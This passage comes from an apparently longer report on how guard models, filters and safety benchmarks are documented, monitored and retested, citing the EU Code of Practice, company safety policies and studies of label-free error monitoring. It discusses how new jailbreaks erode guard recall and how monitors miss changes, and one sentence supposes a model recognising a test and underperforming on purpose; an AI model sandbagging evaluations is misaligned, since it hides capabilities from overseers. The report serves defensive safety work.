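This is correct for a document picked at random, but if users mostly ask about the new material, the accuracy they see will be closer to 0.80.

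For two models that vote, Zhao suggests taking the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate. This rule can fail for guard models. Suppose two guards catch 80% and 60% of harmful prompts and their errors are independent. An application that blocks a prompt only if both guards flag it will catch 48%, which is less than either guard would catch alone. If one flag is enough, it will catch 92%, but it will also block more harmless prompts than either would alone. The combined claim depends on how the application uses the two answers, so the team should test the combination.

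A record that stays attached to data when it is reused could still solve a problem that separate documents cannot. When OpenAI reused answers that the "Nerdy" reward had shaped, the people assembling the next dataset could have learned about the reward's influence from a record attached to those answers.

### A specimen declaration for a guard model

The following declaration is for an imaginary guard, and all its figures are invented. It divides the work as ISO 26262 does, so each condition comes with something the integrator must show.

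| Item | The supplier's declaration | What the integrator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Example Guard 2.1, with the hash of its file | The installed file has the same hash |
| Purpose | Flags harmful requests in users' messages to a chatbot | The application uses it for nothing else |
| Policy | Content policy version 7, May 2026 | Its own policy matches, or it has tested the differences |
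| Languages | English, Spanish and Hindi | Messages in other languages go to another check |
| Input length | Up to 4,000 tokens | Longer messages go to another check |
| Threshold | 0.62, set to flag 1% of harmless English messages from real users | The rate on a sample of its own harmless messages |
| Test date | October 2026 | No change to the guard since then |
| Attack cut-off | No jailbreaks newer than 31 August 2026 | Results for newer attacks it knows about |
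| Known exclusions | Images, tool calls, prompt injection, attacks over several turns | Another safeguard for each one that the application allows |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | A new declaration by that date |

The supplier also reports both error rates for each language, with the number of test messages:

| Language | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) |
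| Spanish | 28 of 2,000 (1.4%) | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) |
| Hindi | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 70 of 500 (14.0%) |

The counts let an integrator judge how precise the rates are. For harmful Hindi messages, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 17%. An average across the three languages would hide that the guard flags almost four times as many harmless messages in Hindi as in English.

The integrator can check the threshold with little work. If the guard flags 1% of the application's harmless English messages, it should flag about 10 in a sample of 1,000, and chance will rarely raise that above 17. A count of 40 would mean the application's traffic differs from the supplier's test data. Checking the miss rate takes more work, because the integrator has to write or collect harmful messages. Until the integrator does this, it has to rely on the supplier's figure for the miss rate.

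The integrator can use the attack cut-off to see which attacks the test could have included, while the expiry date limits how long anyone may rely on the result. The security company Sangfor met a new kind of threat every few days, so even the five months between this test and its expiry may be too long for some applications.

### How complete the documents are, and who reads them

Existing documents contain much less than this specimen. Dhar and colleagues used public sources to try to fill in their own card for three models. For OLMo 2 7B Instruct, they found only a single safety score averaged over six datasets, so they could not tell how the model handled any particular risk. They found no specific safety results for Qwen3 4B Base or Gemini Flash 2.0. Qwen's announcement said that training covered 119 languages but did not clearly identify the languages tested.

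Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The missing setting was usually the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

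The median benchmark had only three of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). This figure probably understates how well the benchmarks are documented, because the software had found descriptive cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Many fields may be empty even though the benchmark's own paper contains the information. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was empty in every case, but developers have to volunteer that information and the system was new.

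There is less evidence on whether people read such documents. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The policy specialists said that people in their field had little time for technical detail and needed clear conclusions, so their system has a plain-language summary as well as a research view. Participants generally liked it, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. The interviews did not measure whether the cards improved anyone's decisions.

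### The objection from Perspective

Jigsaw published model cards and advice on thresholds for Perspective, but researchers still used it for unsuitable purposes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the recommended thresholds were valid only for particular texts and tasks, yet each study chose its own threshold, often without reporting it. More detailed documents might not help if researchers ignored these.

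Part of this failure came from the documents, which left out the limit on input length and did not say who had labelled the training data. Many researchers also used Perspective through RealToxicityPrompts or HELM and had little reason to open Jigsaw's documentation. At least one team, which applied Perspective to debates in Canada's parliament, did address the mismatch with the tool's stated purpose.

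Software could enforce some declarations without relying on readers. A program can refuse to load an expired guard, compare hashes, and send long messages or unsupported languages to another check. But it can only enforce conditions written into its rules. Zhao's sample policy allows deployment if resistance to jailbreaks exceeds 0.95 and two other conditions hold, but it never reads the context field, so a score from English tests would allow the same system to be deployed in Hindi. To prevent this, the policy would need a description of the deployment to compare with the context field, much as Ariane 5's specification needed the rocket's trajectory.

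Software also cannot easily check whether toxicity is a good measure of political incivility. For such questions of judgement, Zhao suggests that the software block deployment unless an expert has signed a statement.

The other reply is to make the integrator responsible, as in the car industry. The integrator knows its own users and policy, while the supplier of a downloadable guard may not even know who uses it. But ZVEI warns that customers easily overlook the work this involves, and *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in dividing that work among carmakers and suppliers. A supplier could also protect itself by listing enough exclusions to rule out every real application. A small team that downloads a free guard may be unable to do the required tests, and outside regulated fields it may not be obliged to do them.

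Reviewers also need to check the reasoning behind a signed declaration. The Ariane inquiry board recommended that reviewers examine the substance of an argument, not just confirm that someone had done a check. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the horizontal-velocity variable unprotected, but the board found no evidence that anyone had tested that decision against trajectory data.

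## Rules for when a safety tool must be tested again

A revalidation trigger is an event, date or measured signal that obliges someone to test a tool again. The expiry date in a scope declaration is one example. Laws and company policies contain many such triggers, but most concern the AI model, and few apply directly to the filters, judges and benchmarks that developers use to make a model safe or to test it.

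### What events, dates and measured signals miss

An event trigger requires a retest after a specified change, such as a new model version, language or use. The team has to know about the change, and Perspective's users often didn't know when Jigsaw had updated it. A date trigger works even if nobody notices a change, and weekly retraining of a jailbreak detector similarly runs on a schedule. But a tool can fail the day after a scheduled test. A shift in a measured signal, such as a guard model's scores, can trigger a test at any time, but only if the failure affects that signal.

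| Trigger | Example | A failure it could catch | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Retest a probe after every model update | The Mistral update after which a probe caught half as many harmful prompts | The rising miss rate of the 2023 jailbreak detector, which nobody had changed |
| Date | Retest every six months | The decline of that jailbreak detector | OpenAI's sycophantic update, which was in general use for only a few days |
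| Measured signal | Retest when the distribution of a guard's scores shifts | A new category of harm that makes up a tenth of the traffic | A rare new harm |

### The European Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains some of the most detailed official triggers. Companies that sign the voluntary Code use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

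Before releasing such a model, a company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which this justification "would no longer hold". The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come true.
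- The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially.
- People use the model in a materially different way.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments undermine "the external validity of model evaluations", meaning how well test results predict behaviour outside the test.

The last example could cover an outdated benchmark. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

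The Code also requires a company to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the models' capabilities, tendencies and affordances (the tools and access they have) are unchanged or a more capable model will follow within a month. The first exemption can apply even when a filter has become less effective, because attackers can find new jailbreaks while the model behind the filter stays the same. The company then has to notice the problem in another way.

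Other parts of the Code partly fill this gap. Companies must review their whole safety framework every twelve months, or sooner if, for example, their safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". When companies evaluate safeguards, they must test them under attack and consider how likely the safeguards' effectiveness is to change. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose, based for instance on time, training compute or user access.

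### Relying on evidence from an earlier model

Under the Code, a company may keep any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It may also classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. It then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, and if the classification holds for every risk, the six-monthly updates are no longer required. The new model must meet three conditions:

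- The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model's scores are all "lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. Lower is safer here because the benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

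The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have passed a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. If the model loses its reference status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

If the benchmark is saturated, a far more capable model could still meet the benchmark condition. The Code reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin. The condition about differences covers only known differences, and a company may not know that an update has weakened an old probe until it tests the probe.

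### Substantial changes in other laws

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". The assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the guard model in a recruitment chatbot could qualify, but a new wave of jailbreaks could not, because the system itself would be unchanged. These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

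California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their risk assessments. The law lets these larger developers decide whether a modification is substantial, but they must explain how they decide in their published safety frameworks and review those frameworks at least once a year.

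The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed approach to medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. For many devices, a manufacturer must make a new submission before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the data and tests for each, the results the device must achieve, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make changes "consistent with" it without a new submission if the device passes the planned tests.

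The developer of a guard model could write a similar plan. It might allow weekly retraining on new jailbreaks if each version catches at least 90% of a fixed test set and flags at most 1% of harmless messages, but require full validation for a new language. Setting the thresholds in advance makes it harder to relax them for a release the company is eager to ship. However, such a plan covers only changes the developer makes, and EuroSCORE, the heart surgery risk model, became badly calibrated without anyone changing it.

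### What the companies' own policies cover

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set out when or how often the company evaluates its models. The table compares three of them: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

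| Company | What prompts a new assessment | How it covers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months since the last Risk Report; a public model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Each Risk Report describes them and discusses their effectiveness |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A new or updated deployment that could reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses | They must sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment |
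| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A model reaches a tracked or critical capability level | Safety case reviews examine whether they make the risk acceptable |

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, so it can wait until the next report to cover a model it considers only slightly more capable. It plans to keep filters against chemical and biological weapons requests "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first set of such filters. It also continually looks for new jailbreaks through its own attack tests and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. These searches could reveal that a filter has weakened, but apart from the regular Risk Reports, the policy names no event or date that requires Anthropic to retest a particular filter.

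The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new data appear. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises version 2 for containing almost nothing about the evaluations. In August 2026, OpenAI tested its upcoming model Astra and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Version 2 requires safeguards for a model at the critical level during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework after this finding and the Hugging Face break-in, so the triggers in the table may not last.

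In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked levels, which prompt a proportionate assessment once a risk is significant but before the model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that, for models at certain critical levels, the company extended its safety case reviews from external launches to large internal rollouts. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

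Under all three policies, the company considers safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the main event triggers depend on what the model can do, so a weakened filter would not set them off. The policies also rely on capability tests. If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, the company may not realise that the model has reached a threshold.

### Rescoring a control set

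The simplest measured signal that a tool needs retesting is a change in its scores on a control set, a fixed collection of items that a team scores repeatedly. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore the control set each time they add a model and, if the results change, rescore the stored outputs of all earlier models. If access restrictions prevent them from rescoring a model's outputs, they should mark its results as outdated or remove them.

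A control set can be small. About one in ten prompts in RealToxicityPrompts crossed the 0.5 threshold between 2020 and 2023. A random sample of 50 would have had a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one of these prompts. The check needs no labels and only a few requests to the service.

A control set can reveal changes in the tool but not in what the tool is used on. A judge might give the same verdicts on the control set for years and still misjudge a new model's answers.

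### Estimating a guard's errors without labels

Sandoval and Topcu proposed Regime-Conditional Verification in August 2026 for cases in which the guard stays the same but the traffic changes. It adds two small probes that read the guard's activations, one for exchanges the guard has classified as safe and one for those it has classified as unsafe. Each probe estimates the probability that the guard's verdict is wrong under the deployer's policy. If that probability exceeds 50%, the system reverses the verdict. A monitor also tracks the estimates and raises an alarm if signs of error become more frequent. Training the probes requires labelled examples, but monitoring does not.

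After an alarm, the team labels 300 exchanges and retrains the probes. It accepts the retrained probes if, on another 300 labelled exchanges, recall has fallen by no more than five percentage points and the false positive rate has risen by no more than five. It can make four attempts, each with 300 further training labels. If all four fail, it retrains the guard itself.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
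| Unsafe exchanges the guard had missed that the probes caught | 29–81%, depending on the guard and dataset |
| False alarms on unchanged traffic | 14 of 90 runs |
| Changes in traffic repaired within four attempts | 79 of 100 |
| Changes repaired using all available labels | 87 of 100 |
| Labels used per change, within the four-attempt limit | Median 600, maximum 1,500 |

The repairs achieved less than these counts suggest. The new probes had higher recall than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs, and the median change was 1.4 points. The standard error of a recall measurement was three to seven points, about as large as the permitted five-point loss, so a single result is weak evidence of whether a repair worked. Some alarms may have come from new material that hardly affected accuracy.

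Sandoval and Topcu tried retraining the guard, the last resort, for only one change. Retraining raised the guard's own recall by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs the retrained guard blocked too many harmless exchanges. With newly fitted probes, the retrained guard met the earlier standard in all five runs.

The monitor also had trouble with repeated changes. After each repair, it treated the new material as normal traffic, and in two of five sequences of changes it later failed to react to another new harm. Because there was no alarm, the team collected no labels, so nobody could tell how much damage that harm had done.

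All the changes were simulated. The monitoring tests used one guard model and single English exchanges, and GPT-5 Nano supplied the labels. The method also needs access to the guard's activations, which commercial services rarely provide. The simpler monitor, which compares the guard's scores over time, detected the same 100 changes slightly later, when new material made up a median of 13.4% of traffic instead of 11.5%, but it raised no false alarms in 90 runs. For a team that only needs to know when to retest, the simpler monitor looks like the better choice.

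### The cost of detecting a fall in recall

An alarm tells a team that something may have changed. To find out whether recall has fallen, the team needs labelled harmful examples. If p₀ is the old recall and p₁ the lower recall it wants to detect, the number of examples is approximately

n = [z₁ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the result is

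n = [1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300]² / 0.05² ≈ 150

The team would expect seven or eight misses among 150 examples if recall were still 95%, and 15 if it had fallen to 90%. The formula applies when the old recall is known exactly. If the old recall was estimated from a test of the same size, each test needs about 340 harmful examples. Detecting a fall of one point, to 94%, takes more than 3,000 examples even if the old recall is known exactly.

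If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a random sample needs about 150,000 messages to contain 150 harmful ones. Labeling the sample at 30 seconds per message takes 1,250 hours.

Targeted sampling reduces the work by concentrating on messages that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose an application receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its detector flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows where the harmful messages are before and after a new jailbreak, which the detector scores very low, reduces recall.

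| Messages | Total | Harmful, recall 95% | Harmful, recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 10,900 | 950 | 900 |
| Not flagged, highest-scoring 1% | about 9,900 | 40 | 40 |
| All others | about 979,200 | 10 | 60 |

If the team samples at random from the first two groups together, almost 5% of the messages are harmful, so it needs about 3,200 labels instead of 150,000. But its estimate of recall leaves out every harmful message in the third group. The estimate is 96.0% (950 out of 990) before the new jailbreak and 95.7% (900 out of 940) afterwards, so the team would almost certainly miss the fall in actual recall.

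The standard correction is to also sample messages from the third group and weight each one by the number of messages it represents. This removes the bias on average, but estimates from a small sample vary widely. A sample of 1,000 messages from that group has a 94% chance of containing none of the group's 60 harmful messages. If the sample contains one, it counts as about 979 harmful messages, and the estimated recall drops to 47%.

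A team can also look for candidates in ways that don't depend on the detector's score, such as reviewing user complaints or running a second detector that makes different mistakes. It can instead write or collect 150 recent attacks and run them through the detector, which requires no sampling of traffic. This measures recall only on those attacks, so the team has to judge how closely they resemble what real users send.

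### Testing too often or too rarely

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that full revalidation after every update is often impractical because of computing costs, delays or missing data. They propose calculating a range of weights within which a model keeps a required level of performance on its old task. A developer could then make any update within that range without repeating the test. They tried the method on tasks including image recognition and hate speech classification. Since the guarantee applies only to the old kind of data, it would not show that a guard still works against new jailbreaks or in a new language.

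Excessive testing can also make a system less safe. The security company Sangfor updates its guard within about a day of confirming a new threat, and validating each update for a month would leave its customers exposed. False alarms also use up labels (at least 600 per alarm under Sandoval and Topcu's procedure), and staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

The harm from testing too rarely is harder to see, because it often falls on users or other people outside the company. In principle, a test is worth doing if it costs less than the probability of a serious failure multiplied by the harm the test would prevent. If a test costs $10,000 and an undetected failure would do $1 million of damage, the test is worth doing when the chance of failure is above 1%. A company that counts only its own losses will test less often than it should under this rule.

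Failure is also more likely after some triggers than others. Model updates often make a probe's threshold unreliable, and checking the threshold takes only stored harmless prompts, so teams should check it after every update. They can reserve more demanding recall tests for a failed check, a new language or use, a new kind of attack, or an expiry date. The European Code's combination of light tests and full assessments follows the same logic.

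It is less clear who should pay for retesting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that few outside organisations can do it. It also warns that a review of a developer's safety argument describes one point in time and may miss later degradation. Under the European Code, developers give selected outside evaluators free access to their models, and smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support.

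For most event triggers, the party that makes the change should pay for the new test, because it knows about the change and decides how often to make one. A supplier that upgrades a classifier without changing its name would pay to test the new version, and a company that offers its chatbot in Hindi would pay for the Hindi labels. New jailbreaks come from attackers, who will not pay for testing, so companies that use the same guard could share the cost of a regularly updated test set. Public money could support free guards whose developers earn nothing from them. Someone other than the payer should choose the test items, because the payer usually wants the tool to pass.
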